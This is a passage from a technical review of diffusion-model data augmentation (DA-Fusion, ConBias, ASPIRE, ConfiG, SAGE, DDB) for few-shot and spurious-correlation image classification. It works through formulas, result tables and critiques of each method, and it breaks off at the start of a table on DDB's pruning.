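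Here $x_0$ is a training photograph of class $y$, $w_y$ is the vector of that class's new word, and $c(w_y)$ is the encoded prompt. This is the usual diffusion training loss, but only the vectors change and the network's weights $\theta$ stay fixed. The new word can therefore only represent something the model can already draw. Each vector starts as a copy of the one for "the", which carries no information about the class, and training runs for 1,000 steps.

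### Redrawing and mixing

DA-Fusion then uses SDEdit and the prompt with the new word to make ten versions of each photograph, each with an edit strength picked at random from 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Under Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, the photograph's weight at these strengths is 0.82, 0.53, 0.24 and 0.07. Some versions therefore stay close to the photograph, while about a quarter keep almost nothing of it and come mainly from the learned word. Trabucco and colleagues call this "stacking", although each version gets only one strength.

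With ten synthetic images for every real one, the synthetic images could easily dominate training. To prevent this, DA-Fusion fixes their share. For each place in a training batch, it picks a photograph $X_i$ and one of its redrawn versions $\tilde X_{ij}$ at random and uses

$$\begin{cases} X_i & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha\\ \tilde X_{ij} & \text{with probability } \alpha\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, about 16 of the 32 images in a batch are synthetic.

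In their 2026 comparison of diffusion methods, Li and colleagues found that this rule works well for networks pretrained on ImageNet, but that a network trained from scratch does much better when all the synthetic images are added to the training set. On Caltech-101 (photographs of everyday objects and animals), a network trained from scratch reached 50.0% accuracy without synthetic images. With images from Diff-Aug, a method closely related to DA-Fusion, it reached 55.9% under DA-Fusion's rule and 71.4% when all the images were added.

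### The few-shot tests

Trabucco and colleagues tested DA-Fusion on three main data sets. PASCAL VOC and COCO contain everyday photographs with 20 and 80 classes, and each photograph takes the label of its largest object. The researchers collected the third data set, Leafy Spurge, themselves by taking drone photographs 50 metres above the ground in western Montana. The task is to tell whether an invasive weed grows in the photographed area.

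The classifier was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and only its final layer was trained on the new images. The first baseline was standard augmentation with random flips. The second was Real Guidance, the plain SDEdit method from the airliner test, this time at a strength of 0.5.

DA-Fusion beat flips by up to 10 points on PASCAL VOC and COCO, and beat both competitors on all three data sets. It also did better than RandAugment and CutMix on PASCAL VOC. Each score is the best validation accuracy from checks made every 200 steps, so the scores of all methods are somewhat optimistic.

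DA-Fusion helps most when training images are scarce. With 80% of the full Leafy Spurge set as training data, it gained only 1.0 point over flips and rotations.

In one ablation, using four edit strengths instead of a single strength of 0.5 increased DA-Fusion's gain over standard augmentation by 51% overall. The share of synthetic images, $\alpha$, mattered less. In another ablation, DA-Fusion beat Real Guidance with $\alpha$ at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and 0.7 was marginally better than 0.5. Li and colleagues likewise found that accuracy depends much more on edit strength than on this share.

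### Did the model supply pictures from the internet?

A gain of 10 points could have two different causes. DA-Fusion may get more out of the few photographs it has by varying them in useful ways. Or the gain may come from what Stable Diffusion learned from huge numbers of internet images of boats and dogs. In that case, the classifier trained on its images is no longer learning from only a few examples, while the classifier trained on flipped photographs still is. Stable Diffusion may even reproduce particular photographs. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery* (Somepalli, 2023) found cases in which it copied its training data.

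Trabucco and colleagues used two guards against this leakage. The first hides the class names, so Real Guidance gets only the prompt "a photo" and DA-Fusion has to learn its own word for each class. With the names hidden, Real Guidance did about as well as flipping the images, so the researchers suspect that its gains in earlier work came from the class name.

Hiding the name doesn't remove the model's knowledge of the class, though. The new word starts out neutral, but training can move it close to the existing word "boat".

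The second guard therefore deletes the classes from the diffusion model's weights before DA-Fusion learns its words. This reduced the largest gain from 10 points to about 5. Some of the lost gain probably came from leaked knowledge, although deleting a class may also make the model worse at drawing anything similar. The remaining 5 points may also include some leakage, because textual inversion may be able to recover part of what was deleted.

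When the researchers searched internet images for "a drone image of leafy spurge", the top results were close-ups of related plants, and the species itself first appeared in 35th place. DA-Fusion still helped on the Leafy Spurge data set, so leaked pictures can't easily explain all of its gains.

The leakage may not matter to someone who only wants an accurate classifier. But if the useful information comes from internet photographs, it may be better to use those photographs directly. Burg, Wenzel and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Image retrieval outperforms diffusion models on data augmentation*. Adapting the diffusion model to the target data, as DA-Fusion does, worked better than using simple prompts, but adding the real images' nearest neighbours from the diffusion model's own training data worked better still. *The NeurIPS 2024 Preshow* (2024), a review of conference papers by the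 software company Voxel51, describes a later study with the same outcome for fine-tuning CLIP.

These results concern general accuracy and may not carry over to missing contexts. The nearest neighbours of a photo of a gull over the sea are mostly other photos of gulls over the sea. To fill an empty group, a researcher would have to search for photos of gulls in forests, which are rare. The main advantage of editing over retrieval is that it can create images that don't already exist.

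### DA-Fusion three years on

Li and colleagues reimplemented DA-Fusion and its competitors under the same conditions. The first three rows of this table show networks trained from scratch on everyday classes, the next two show pretrained networks on narrow classes, and the last two show networks trained from scratch on medical images.

| Data set (images per class) | Ordinary training | Mixup | Real Guidance | DA-Fusion |
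|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (25) | 49.95% | 51.75% | 67.20% | 67.65% |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 55.22% | 58.06% | 66.69% | 66.74% |
| ImageNet (25) | 22.37% | 23.54% | 39.07% | 38.87% |
| Bird species (5) | 52.24% | 48.51% | 52.78% | 59.37% |
| Aircraft (5) | 32.26% | 31.45% | 32.93% | 33.43% |
| Blood cells (5) | 60.00% | 60.33% | 70.67% | 63.91% |
| Skin lesions (10) | 39.62% | 40.67% | 42.29% | 38.71% |

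On everyday classes, DA-Fusion and Real Guidance both gain between 11 and 18 points, far more than Mixup. Real Guidance, which here has the class name in its prompt and does no fine-tuning, scores within half a point of DA-Fusion, so the learned word adds almost nothing when the model already has a good word for the class. The learned word adds 6.6 points for bird species, where the existing words are less reliable. It makes results worse on medical images, where the diffusion model can't learn the subtle differences between types of cell from a few examples.

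Leakage would also explain why Real Guidance's accuracy on Caltech-101 rose from 55.0% at an edit strength of 0.1 to 65.4% at 0.9. At 0.9, the photograph's weight is only about 0.12, so the images depend heavily on what the model learned from other data. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to the greater variety of the images, which is compatible with leakage.

Real photographs remained more useful than synthetic ones. A network trained on all the real Caltech-101 images reached 54.3% accuracy. One trained on a fifth of them plus twenty synthetic images for each reached only 49.6%, though its training set was more than four times as large. Synthetic images were a better substitute when more real ones were kept. With 40% of the real images and five synthetic ones for each, accuracy was 54.6%, about the same as with the full real set.

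The gains also disappear on Semi-iNat, a more realistic collection of 810 species of animals, plants and fungi with between 5 and 80 images each. Li and colleagues tested four diffusion methods on it, not including DA-Fusion, and all four lowered species classification accuracy, from 41.9% to between 32.9% and 39.0%.

Diff-Aug's accuracy with five images per bird species fell from 60.4% to 44.7% when the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 instead of version 1.5. The newer model's pictures looked better but lost the markings that identify a species. The researchers used the older model's fine-tuning procedure, so a procedure made for the newer one might do better.

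### What happens to a spurious correlation?

Neither Trabucco and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested a data set with a deliberate spurious correlation, so DA-Fusion's effect on one has to be inferred from how the method works. The loss for the new word covers the whole photograph and has no term that separates the object from its context. The waterbirds in the Waterbirds data set belong to many species, and water is the most obvious thing their training photographs share, so the word for "waterbird" is likely to mean something like "bird on a lake".

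Trabucco and colleagues raise a similar concern about Leafy Spurge. The photographs without the weed show green fields, brown fields and woodland, and the researchers weren't sure whether one word could represent all of these without losing variety. Using a separate word for every image gained 1.2 points over flips and rotations, compared with 1.0 for a single shared word. A word fitted to a single waterbird on land should at least not include water, but fine-tuning takes more compute as the number of images grows.

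The effect on the groups follows from the mixing rule. Let $p$ be the share of a class's training images that break the correlation, which is 5% for waterbirds. Let $s$ be the share of redrawn images whose background comes from the learned word instead of the photograph, and $w$ the share of those in which the word produces the unusual background. Since DA-Fusion picks its source photographs evenly, the share of exceptions in training becomes

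$$p' = (1-\alpha s)\,p + \alpha s\, w$$

If the word reproduces the training contexts in their original proportions, then $w = p$ and the share stays at 5%. If the word always produces water, and only the strongest quarter of the edits take their background from it ($s = 0.25$), the share falls to 4.4%. The word could plausibly produce only water, because strong guidance makes generated images less varied and DA-Fusion uses a guidance scale of 7.5. In ALIA's version of Waterbirds, where $p$ is zero, the minority group stays empty unless the word sometimes produces land. ALIA avoids this problem by naming a setting in each prompt.

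This calculation may be too pessimistic, because a classifier can benefit from changes to a background even when its type stays the same. In the airliner test, Real Guidance did not specify a setting and made only weak edits, yet it helped somewhat on the missing groups.

An early version of the DA-Fusion paper includes an experiment with masks that the latest version leaves out. The experiment used inpainting to redraw only the object or only the background of PASCAL VOC and COCO images. DA-Fusion beat Real Guidance with either mask. Its lead was larger for backgrounds than for objects, but both leads were smaller than when the methods redrew the whole image. Redrawing only the background protects the object, but the prompt is still "a photo of a ClassX". If ClassX has come to represent water as well as gulls, the model would paint water around the gull again, and it might also add a second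 gull.

A possible fix is to describe the background while the model learns the word, so that the word only has to represent the object. Li and colleagues tried this for a different reason, adding Qwen3-VL's description of each training image, which could mention the surroundings, to the fine-tuning prompts. Accuracy with Diff-Aug fell from 60.4% to 54.9% on five images per bird species. They suspect that longer prompts make it harder for the model to learn the new class. But their test birds appear in the same kinds of places as the training birds, so the experiment could show the harm from separating bird from background but not the benefit.

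Descriptions did help when they were used only at the generation stage. Borrowing the description of another training image raised Diff-Aug's accuracy on the same birds by 0.8 points. Naming a new condition made a much larger difference on DomainNet, which shows the same objects in six styles. Li and colleagues started with only photographs as training images and used the diffusion models to add sketches and paintings. The best method raised accuracy on sketches from 2.3% to 24.9% and doubled accuracy on photographs. Stable Diffusion was trained on many sketches, so part of the gain again comes from internet data.

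Diff-Mix, another method in the comparison, changes the object and keeps the context by redrawing a photograph from one class using the learned word for another. SDEdit tends to lose the object before the broad colours of the scene, which is a weakness when editing backgrounds but useful here. Given a photograph of a gull over the sea and the learned word for "landbird", Diff-Mix should produce a landbird over the sea, which belongs to one of the groups missing from ALIA's training set.

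Diff-Mix can be compared fairly with Diff-Aug, which keeps the class unchanged, because both use the same fine-tuned diffusion model. With five images per class, Diff-Mix scored 3.3 points higher on birds and 4.4 higher on aircraft, but 3.7 lower on blood cells. The gains may come from greater variety in general, since these data sets have no deliberate link between class and context. Diff-Mix also depends on the learned words. If the word for "landbird" also encodes forest, the model may paint trees over the sea.

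## How can a method find out which contexts are missing?

ALIA makes many of its edits to groups that already have plenty of images, because it does not work out which groups are missing. The missing groups in Waterbirds are known because the benchmark's designers created the correlation on purpose. For a new data set, a researcher has to find the misleading contexts first. Five methods published since 2024 try to do this automatically.

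### Counting what appears with each class

The simplest approach is to count how often each class appears with each context. ConBias, the method in *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2024), starts from a list of the concepts each training image shows besides the labelled object, such as "ocean", "tree" or "surfboard". It builds a graph in which every class and every concept is a node, and each link is labelled with the number of images that contain both of its nodes. It also counts combinations of up to four concepts.

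For a class $i$ and a combination of concepts $C$ that appears in $n_i(C)$ images of that class, the number of images to generate is

$$\max_j n_j(C) - n_i(C)$$

The program starts with the largest combinations and updates the counts of the smaller ones as it goes, so it doesn't correct the same imbalance twice. Here is an invented example with 100 waterbirds and 100 landbirds.

| Concepts in the image | Waterbirds | Landbirds | Landbirds after the first row | Images to generate |
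|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach and ocean | 40 | 2 | 40 | 38 landbirds |
| Beach | 50 | 5 | 43 | 7 landbirds |
| Ocean | 70 | 4 | 42 | 28 landbirds |
| Tree | 6 | 80 | 80 | 74 waterbirds |
| Bamboo | 0 | 30 | 30 | None |

The 38 landbirds on a beach by the ocean also count towards "beach" and "ocean", which leaves only 7 to add for "beach" and 28 for "ocean". If the program didn't update these counts, it would generate 45 and 66 instead, and the new images would create the opposite imbalance.

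Bamboo gets no images, even though it separates the two classes perfectly, because ConBias compares only combinations that occur with every class. By this definition it can correct a context that is rare for a class but not one that is absent. (The sampling algorithm in the paper's appendix doesn't repeat the condition, so the software may behave differently.)

To make a new image, Stable Diffusion generates a scene from a prompt that lists the concepts, a CLIP filter checks that the scene contains them, and the program pastes a cut-out bird onto it. This is closer to background swapping than to inpainting, the paper's term for it, because the bird isn't there when the model generates the scene. The method requires an object mask for every photograph used.

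The table gives the results on Waterbirds. The last column is the accuracy on landbirds on water and waterbirds on land taken together.

| Training data | Class-balanced accuracy | Accuracy on minority groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 67.1% | 44.9% |
| With ALIA | 69.6% | 48.2% |
| With RandAugment | 73.7% | 60.2% |
| With ConBias, edits by InstructPix2Pix | 72.9% | 60.5% |
| With ConBias, pasted birds | 77.9% | 69.3% |

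The fourth row is the most informative, because ALIA also used InstructPix2Pix on Waterbirds. When the contexts were chosen by counting, accuracy on the minority groups was 12 points higher than with ALIA, and protecting the birds with masks added another 9 points. But RandAugment did as well as the InstructPix2Pix version without generating any images.

The baseline is also weak. Chakraborty and colleagues list 4,795 training images, the full Waterbirds set with its 240 exceptions. With ordinary training on that set, Kirichenko and colleagues reached 74.9% accuracy on the worst group, which is higher than ConBias reached on the minority groups as a whole.

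Counting combinations seems to add little. In UrbanCars, city and country cars appear with misleading backgrounds and misleading objects. Accuracy on the cars in unusual surroundings was 40.4% with ordinary training, 51.9% when the new images corrected only the backgrounds, and 53.2% with the full graph. The paper also claims that the full graph lost the least accuracy when background and object were both unusual, but its table shows a loss of 41.4 points for the full graph and 38.0 for backgrounds alone.

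On COCO-GB, where the task is to tell men from women in photographs of everyday scenes, ConBias scored 51.4% on the unusual combinations, slightly below the 51.9% of ordinary training. The researchers added only 260 images, to match the number left after ALIA's filters, and they report that accuracy improved as they added more, up to about 1,000.

Counting works only as well as the list of concepts. For Waterbirds, the list comes from Dunlap and colleagues' captions for ALIA and includes "duck", "seagull", "pelican", "beak" and "wing", which describe the birds rather than their backgrounds. If a caption calls a landbird a seagull, the count will show a shortage of landbirds with seagulls, and the program will paste a landbird onto a picture of a seagull.

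### Searching for prompts on which the classifier fails

A count describes the training set, not the classifier trained on it. A network may ignore a lopsided concept such as "surfboard" and depend heavily on another one. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* raises this objection against ALIA, which writes its prompts once and never revises them in the light of the classifier's mistakes. (ALIA's confidence filter does use a classifier, but only to delete edits.)

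The paper's alternative is to learn the prompts from the classifier's errors. As in textual inversion, training adjusts the vectors of a few made-up words, but this search looks for words that make the classifier fail on the generated images:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\big[-L\big(f(\tilde x),\,y\big) + L_{\text{CLIP}}(\tilde x, c_w)\big]$$

Here $\tilde x$ is an image that Stable Diffusion generates around a masked object of class $y$ using the learned prompt $c_w$, and $L(f(\tilde x), y)$ is the classifier's loss on it. The minus sign steers the search towards images with a high loss. $L_{\text{CLIP}}$ pulls the prompt towards the conditions where the user will deploy the classifier. The user can describe them in words or supply unlabelled pictures of them.

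The second term is necessary because a classifier can fail in many ways, most of which will never matter in use. Without it, the search on Waterbirds found odd visual styles that fooled the classifier but resembled neither land nor water. Training on these images worked about as well as training on images from the generic prompt "nature" when few were added, and worse when many were added.

With both terms, the search found the missing groups. The researchers tested it on ALIA's version of Waterbirds, which has no landbirds on water and no waterbirds on land, and used ALIA's seven settings to describe the target. They learned four prompts per class. The waterbird prompts tended to produce land and the landbird prompts water, presumably because the biased classifier has the highest loss on those combinations. So ALIA's captions supplied the list of scenes, and the classifier's errors determined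 which ones to generate for each class.

The best version reached 84.0% on a balanced test set, well above the 71.4% in ALIA's own paper, but much of the difference may come from the masks that protect the birds. The researchers used the same masks with ALIA's prompts, and they claim that their own prompts do better mainly when few generated images are available. On iWildCam, they similarly report that cutting the number of added images from 2,224 to 556 lowered performance by 9 points with ALIA's prompts and by only 1 to 3 points with their own.

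The iWildCam experiment also uses more information. Its target consists of 64 unlabelled images from the test distribution for each of four conditions, day and night at both test locations.

A further experiment tested whether the images have to come from the same classifier that trains on them.

| Prompts learned from the errors of | Accuracy of ResNet-50 | Accuracy of ViT |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier (generic prompt) | 72.94% | 73.07% |
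| ResNet-50 | 83.97% | 72.61% |
| ViT | 83.87% | 77.21% |

The ViT benefited only from prompts learned from its own errors. The ResNet-50 did equally well with either set of prompts, so most of its gain probably came from the match with the test locations.

Searching for a high loss can also reward images that no longer match their label. On iWildCam, the search led the generator to add an elephant next to the labelled animal. The mask kept the original animal intact, but the image no longer had one correct label. The researchers fixed this by rewarding images on which the classifier is unsure instead of wrong, since the classifier is confident when an elephant is clearly visible.

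### Editing contexts out one at a time

*ASPIRE* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) looks for the parts of a photograph that the classifier needs, then uses the findings to make training images. LANCE does something similar, but to test a classifier.

1. They train a classifier in the ordinary way and select some of the training images it gets right. (The paper's introduction says misclassified images, but correct ones make more sense, because the next steps look for edits that turn a right answer into a wrong one.)
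2. A captioning model describes each image, and GPT-4 picks out the objects and the background from the caption, leaving out the labelled object. It also suggests a contrasting background, such as desert for snow.
3. The program removes one object at a time. A detector finds the object, a segmentation model outlines it, and an inpainting model fills the hole.
4. InstructPix2Pix replaces the background with the contrasting one.
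5. Whenever an edit makes the classifier fail, the program records the removed object or background as a suspect and keeps the edited image. It then merges similar phrases and keeps the three most frequent suspects for each class.
6. Textual inversion learns each class from the edited images with those suspects removed, and Stable Diffusion generates new training images from the learned word.

Step 6 partly solves a problem with DA-Fusion, whose learned word for "waterbird" may include water. ASPIRE learns the word from pictures in which the waterbird is no longer on water, so the word is less likely to include water.

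The table shows worst-group accuracy. The middle column is for a diffusion method by Shekoofeh Azizi and others, which adds generated images without looking for misleading contexts.

| Data set | Ordinary training | With untargeted images | With ASPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.4% | 71.8% | 78.7% |
| CelebA (blond or not) | 43.4% | 36.2% | 50.5% |
| SpuCo Dogs (big or small) | 42.3% | 39.6% | 51.6% |
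| Hard ImageNet | 12.6% | 10.7% | 50.1% |

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, nearly all the blond people are women. In SpuCo Dogs, most big dogs are outdoors and most small dogs are indoors. Adding untargeted generated images lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group in all four data sets, as one would expect from a generator that reproduces the correlations in its training photographs.

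The gain on Hard ImageNet is by far the largest. Its training set contains no minority images, according to the paper, so ASPIRE had the most to add there. The researchers collected the test images themselves, 25 with and 25 without the misleading features for each class. ASPIRE gained 4 to 9 points on the other three data sets. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.9% to 89.6%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that average accuracy is maintained.

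The ablation, averaged over all the data sets, suggests that replacing backgrounds matters more than removing objects. Worst-group accuracy was 71.8% with the full method, 70.7% without object removal and 66.4% without background replacement. The paper's text contradicts these numbers by stating that omitting object removal did more harm. Training directly on the edited images, without step 6, gave 65.8%.

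The method's weak point is that it treats a failed prediction as evidence of a misleading context. If InstructPix2Pix damages the gull while replacing the sea, the classifier will fail, the method will add "sea" to its list of suspected contexts, and the damaged gull will help to define the class. Keeping only the three most frequent suspected contexts protects the list from occasional editing errors, but it doesn't remove the damaged pictures from step 6.

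### Images on which a teacher and a student disagree

A classifier can give a wrong answer because the context is misleading or because the object is damaged, and a second, more robust classifier can help to tell which. *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* (Popp, Laube and colleagues, 2025) studies knowledge distillation, in which a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the answers of a large one (the teacher). The teacher is a version of CLIP, and the student trains on photographs with a strong spurious correlation.

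SpuCo Birds is a data set built much like Waterbirds. A student model that had seen only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land disagreed with its teacher on 828 SpuCo Birds test images, and 779 of them (94%) belonged to the two missing groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Disagreement is thus a good sign of a missing context, and finding it requires no group labels.

Their method, ConfiG, makes such images on purpose. It adjusts an image $\tilde x$ of class $y$ to minimise

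$$f_y(\tilde x)^2 + \big(1 - t_y(\tilde x)\big)^2$$

where $f_y$ and $t_y$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the correct class. Some invented probabilities for a landbird show what the loss does.

| Generated image | Student: "landbird" | Teacher: "landbird" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird in a forest | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Landbird over a lake | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
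| Bird that has turned into a gull, over a lake | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.91 |

Only the landbird over a lake has a low loss. The forest scene has a high loss because the student already classifies it correctly, and the gull has a high loss because the teacher detects that its label is wrong. The search for adversarial prompts could not detect this error in its elephant images.

ConfiG applies null-text inversion to a photograph and uses a form of Prompt-to-Prompt to change the object's class while keeping the scene, as Diff-Mix does. It then adjusts the starting noise and the text vectors to lower the loss.

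In the experiments, the training data contained no examples from the minority groups. The CelebA-HQ task is to tell men from women when all the women in training are young and blond and all the men are old and not blond. BAR shows six sports, each tied to certain places in training. The BAR column gives plain accuracy, and the other two give worst-group accuracy.

| Student's training data | SpuCo Birds | CelebA-HQ | BAR |
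|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 13.0% | 53.4% | 37.7% |
| With DA-Fusion | 30.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| With Diff-Mix | 32.1% | 70.6% | 59.3% |
| With ConfiG's class change only | 33.2% | 87.0% | 44.1% |
| With all of ConfiG | 39.5% | 88.2% | 58.7% |
| Teacher | 93.8% | 91.9% | 95.7% |

ConfiG has the best worst-group accuracy on both group data sets, but on CelebA-HQ nearly all of its gain comes from changing the class. The disagreement loss adds 6 points on birds and 15 on sports. A student with 39.5% worst-group accuracy still misclassifies most images in that group.

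DA-Fusion does better than expected from its mixing rule, since its learned words have no obvious way to put waterbirds on land. Distillation may explain some of this, because the student learns from the teacher's prediction for each generated image, not from the intended label, so an edit that changes the bird still gets a sensible label. Popp and colleagues also made 28 Diff-Mix images for every ConfiG image, to match the amount of computation.

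Plain augmentation also closes some of the gap. On the worst group of SpuCo Birds, a student trained on real photographs with stronger crops, flips and CutMix reached 36.6% accuracy, close to the 39.5% that ConfiG reached with basic crops. The two approaches complement each other, since adding ConfiG to the stronger augmentation raised accuracy to 53.1%.

The method depends on a teacher that doesn't share the student's bias. To make CLIP a robust enough teacher, Popp and colleagues had to give it the names of individual bird species and then sort its answers into waterbirds and landbirds. A researcher who doesn't know the misleading context can't easily check that a teacher ignores it. If the teacher and student rely on the same context, they give the same wrong answer and the loss provides no signal.

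### Grouping similar images

Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, assume that images with the same misleading context lie close together in a pretrained network's feature space, so a rare context will show up as a small cluster. Their method uses neither captions nor a teacher.

SAGE turns each training image into a CLIP vector and clusters the vectors within each class. Every cluster gets its own made-up word, and the researchers fine-tune Stable Diffusion on prompts such as "a photo of a waterbird" followed by the word for the cluster. The program then merges clusters whose words have ended up nearly identical, and samples the rest in inverse proportion to their size. For merged groups of size $N_m$, the probability of choosing group $m$ is

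$$P(m) = \frac{1/N_m}{\sum_k 1/N_k}$$

With groups of 900, 90 and 10 images, the probabilities are 1%, 10% and 89%. The rule strongly favours the smallest group, which explains the merging step. If the clustering split the 900 common images into 90 clusters of 10, each would get as many new images as the truly rare group.

On Waterbirds, two of the clusters, with 25 training images each, held birds on the wrong background. The benchmark defines only four groups, but the reported sizes of the balanced sets work out to 39 merged groups, so the other 35 or so must reflect finer differences. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a small cluster may reflect pose or lighting instead of a misleading context, in which case most of the new images could go to birds with an unusual wing position.

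SAGE generates as many new images as there are in the training set. It also generates a second set with the same number of images for every group and refits the classifier's last layer on it. This is deep feature reweighting with synthetic images in place of group-labelled photographs. The table gives worst-group accuracy for each use separately.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Untargeted images added | SAGE's images added | Last layer refitted only | Both |
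|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 73.2% | 70.5% | 77.5% | 88.6% | 89.5% |
| CelebA | 44.6% | 44.1% | 49.8% | 82.6% | 85.7% |
| MetaShift | 64.2% | 65.6% | 70.3% | 73.4% | 79.1% |

Most of SAGE's gain comes from refitting the last layer. The added training images add only 4 to 6 points on their own, about what ASPIRE gained on Waterbirds (also 4.3 points) and CelebA (7.1). So SAGE's lead over ASPIRE in the paper's comparison, 89.5% against 78.7% on Waterbirds, comes mostly from the refitting, which ASPIRE's figure doesn't include.

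The fifth column shows the best of three sizes for the balanced set. On Waterbirds, 12 images per group gave 88.6%, but 8 gave 84.1% and 16 gave 85.9%. SAGE is meant for people without group labels, who would have no direct way to tell which size is best.

### Cues that escape the search

The methods differ most when a group has no photographs at all.

| Method | What it needs besides labelled images | Can it fill an empty group? |
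|---|---|---|
| ConBias | Concepts for each image, object masks | Not by its published definition |
| Guided adversarial prompts | Object masks, a description or pictures of the target | Yes, tested on ALIA's Waterbirds |
| ASPIRE | A captioning model and a language model | Yes, tested on Hard ImageNet |
| ConfiG | A robust teacher | Yes, tested on three data sets |
| SAGE | A pretrained image encoder | No, because it needs at least a small cluster |

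SAGE would miss a group with no images because it clusters each class separately. The forest words it learns from landbirds never appear in a prompt for waterbirds, although the software could presumably combine the two.

A cue can also be missing from the captions. In Geirhos and colleagues' example, a metal token helped a classifier identify a hospital, but a caption would probably not mention the token and might just read "a chest X-ray". ConBias could then not count the token, and ASPIRE could not remove it. Ghosh and colleagues name this dependence on captions as a limitation and hope that better captioning models will reduce it. A better model might well mention the token, but only if it describes objects that small.

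Some cues are hard to describe in words. One camera may give its pictures a faint colour cast or a particular kind of blur, and if that camera took most of the waterbirds, a network can use the difference. The adversarial search and ConfiG have an advantage here because they adjust vectors instead of choosing words. But both are limited to images that Stable Diffusion can generate, and its decoder tends to lose fine detail. SAGE could find the colour cast if CLIP's features reflect it, but CLIP learned from captions, so it may not represent differences that people rarely write about.

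Finally, a method may identify the right context and still fail to generate the object without it. When Ghosh and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a dog sled without a dog, it usually generated the dogs anyway. They avoid the problem by first removing the dogs from real photographs, which works because a dog can be cut out along its outline. This would not work for removing the water context from a swimming duck, because the duck's own shape shows that it is in water.

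## Does it help to mask the object and generate only its surroundings?

A segmentation mask marks the pixels that the diffusion model should leave unchanged, so it should prevent much of the damage that the methods above try to filter out afterwards. ConBias did better with masked birds than with InstructPix2Pix edits, but its two versions differ in more than the mask. *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2024) makes a closer comparison.

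The method starts with training images that an ordinarily trained classifier gets wrong, such as a dog on a bed that it labels "cat". Grad-CAM++, which maps the parts of a picture that led to the classifier's answer, should highlight the bed. Stable Diffusion keeps the highlighted region and repaints the rest to match the correct label, which produces more pictures of dogs on beds. The table gives worst-group accuracy with this mask, with a mask from the older Grad-CAM, and with no mask, where Stable Diffusion redraws the whole picture.

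| Data set | Ordinary training | No mask | Grad-CAM mask | Grad-CAM++ mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 62.2% | 68.8% | 71.0% | 75.3% |
| Waterbirds | 68.8% | 73.5% | 75.5% | 77.9% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 64.5% | 65.1% | 69.6% |

Using the better mask scored 4 to 7 points higher than using no mask. However, that mask leaves the misleading context unchanged and lets the diffusion model redraw the object. The method also relies on a network's mistakes, and the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way made none on its training images.

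### Keeping the scene and repainting the object

*DDB* (Diffusion Driven Balancing; Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) also keeps the context and changes the object. To get a waterbird on land, it starts from a photograph of a landbird on land.

1. Textual inversion learns a new word for each class, in prompts such as "A photo of a [new word] bird". The researchers use 20 to 40 images per class, mainly from the minority groups. They find these through the validation set's group labels or by picking training images with a high loss.
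2. The program selects the training images with the lowest loss in each class, most of which belong to the majority groups.
3. LangSAM, a segmentation model that takes a written prompt, outlines the bird.
4. Stable Diffusion inpaints the outlined region using the other class's word. The landbird becomes a waterbird and the forest stays.
5. Two checks prune the edits that seem to have failed.
6. The classifier trains further on the old and new images, with extra weight on the new ones. On Waterbirds the weights are 6 for one class and 10 for the other.

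Learning the word for "waterbird" from photographs of waterbirds on land should keep water out of its meaning, which DA-Fusion cannot ensure. The supplement to *DDB* shows why this matters on CelebA, where the model should repaint only the hair, but the mask sometimes covers the face as well. Because the word for "non-blond" was learned from photographs of non-blond women, the model then draws a woman's face, so the picture still belongs to the intended group.

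Keeping the real scene and generating a new object avoids artificial backgrounds, but the label is correct only if the generator produces the right object. The new object also has to fit the old outline, so replacing a swimming duck with a landbird would presumably produce a landbird sitting in a lake.

### Does DDB's pruning delete good edits?

Like ALIA's confidence filter, the pruning relies on a classifier that has learned the spurious correlation. Suppose a photograph $x$ of class $i$ has become an edit $x'$ with the new label $i'$. The confidence check deletes the edit if the classifier still gives the old class a probability $p_i(x')$ at or above its average $\Psi_i$ on the training images of that class:

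$$p_i(x') \ge \Psi_i$$

The attribution check measures how much the repainted region raised the classifier's score for the new class, $s_{i'}$. It uses integrated gradients, which add up the gradient of the score along a straight path from the original picture to the edited one. With $M_k$ equal to 1 for pixels inside the mask and 0 elsewhere, the result is

$$\rho = \sum_k M_k\,(x'_k - x_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s_{i'}\big(x+\alpha(x'-x)\big)}{\partial x_k}\,d\alpha$$

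DDB keeps the edit only if $\rho$ exceeds a threshold, which is 1 on Waterbirds. The formula looks like a test of where the classifier directs its attention, but it reduces to something simpler. Summed over all pixels, integrated gradients equal the total change in the score, and the pixels outside the mask hardly change. Therefore

$$\rho \approx s_{i'}(x') - s_{i'}(x)$$

Both checks favour edits that move the biased classifier's prediction towards the new label. Here are invented figures for a landbird in a forest that DDB has tried to turn into a waterbird, with $\Psi_i = 0.98$.

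| Edited picture | Probability of "landbird" | Rise in "waterbird" score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird unchanged | 0.998 | 0.0 | Deleted, rightly |
| Good waterbird, which the classifier notices | 0.50 | 3.0 | Kept, rightly |
| Good waterbird, but the classifier goes by the forest | 0.993 | 0.5 | Deleted, wrongly |
| Waterbird with water painted around it inside the mask | 0.02 | 5.0 | Kept, wrongly |

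So the pruning deletes good edits, and the ones it deletes would teach the classifier most. It is milder than ALIA's filter in that it keeps edits that the classifier confidently labels correctly. A robust teacher like ConfiG's could tell the first and third rows apart.

Even so, pruning improved worst-group accuracy on all three data sets that Yazdan Parast and colleagues tested.

| Data set | Edits made | Edits pruned | Without pruning | With pruning |
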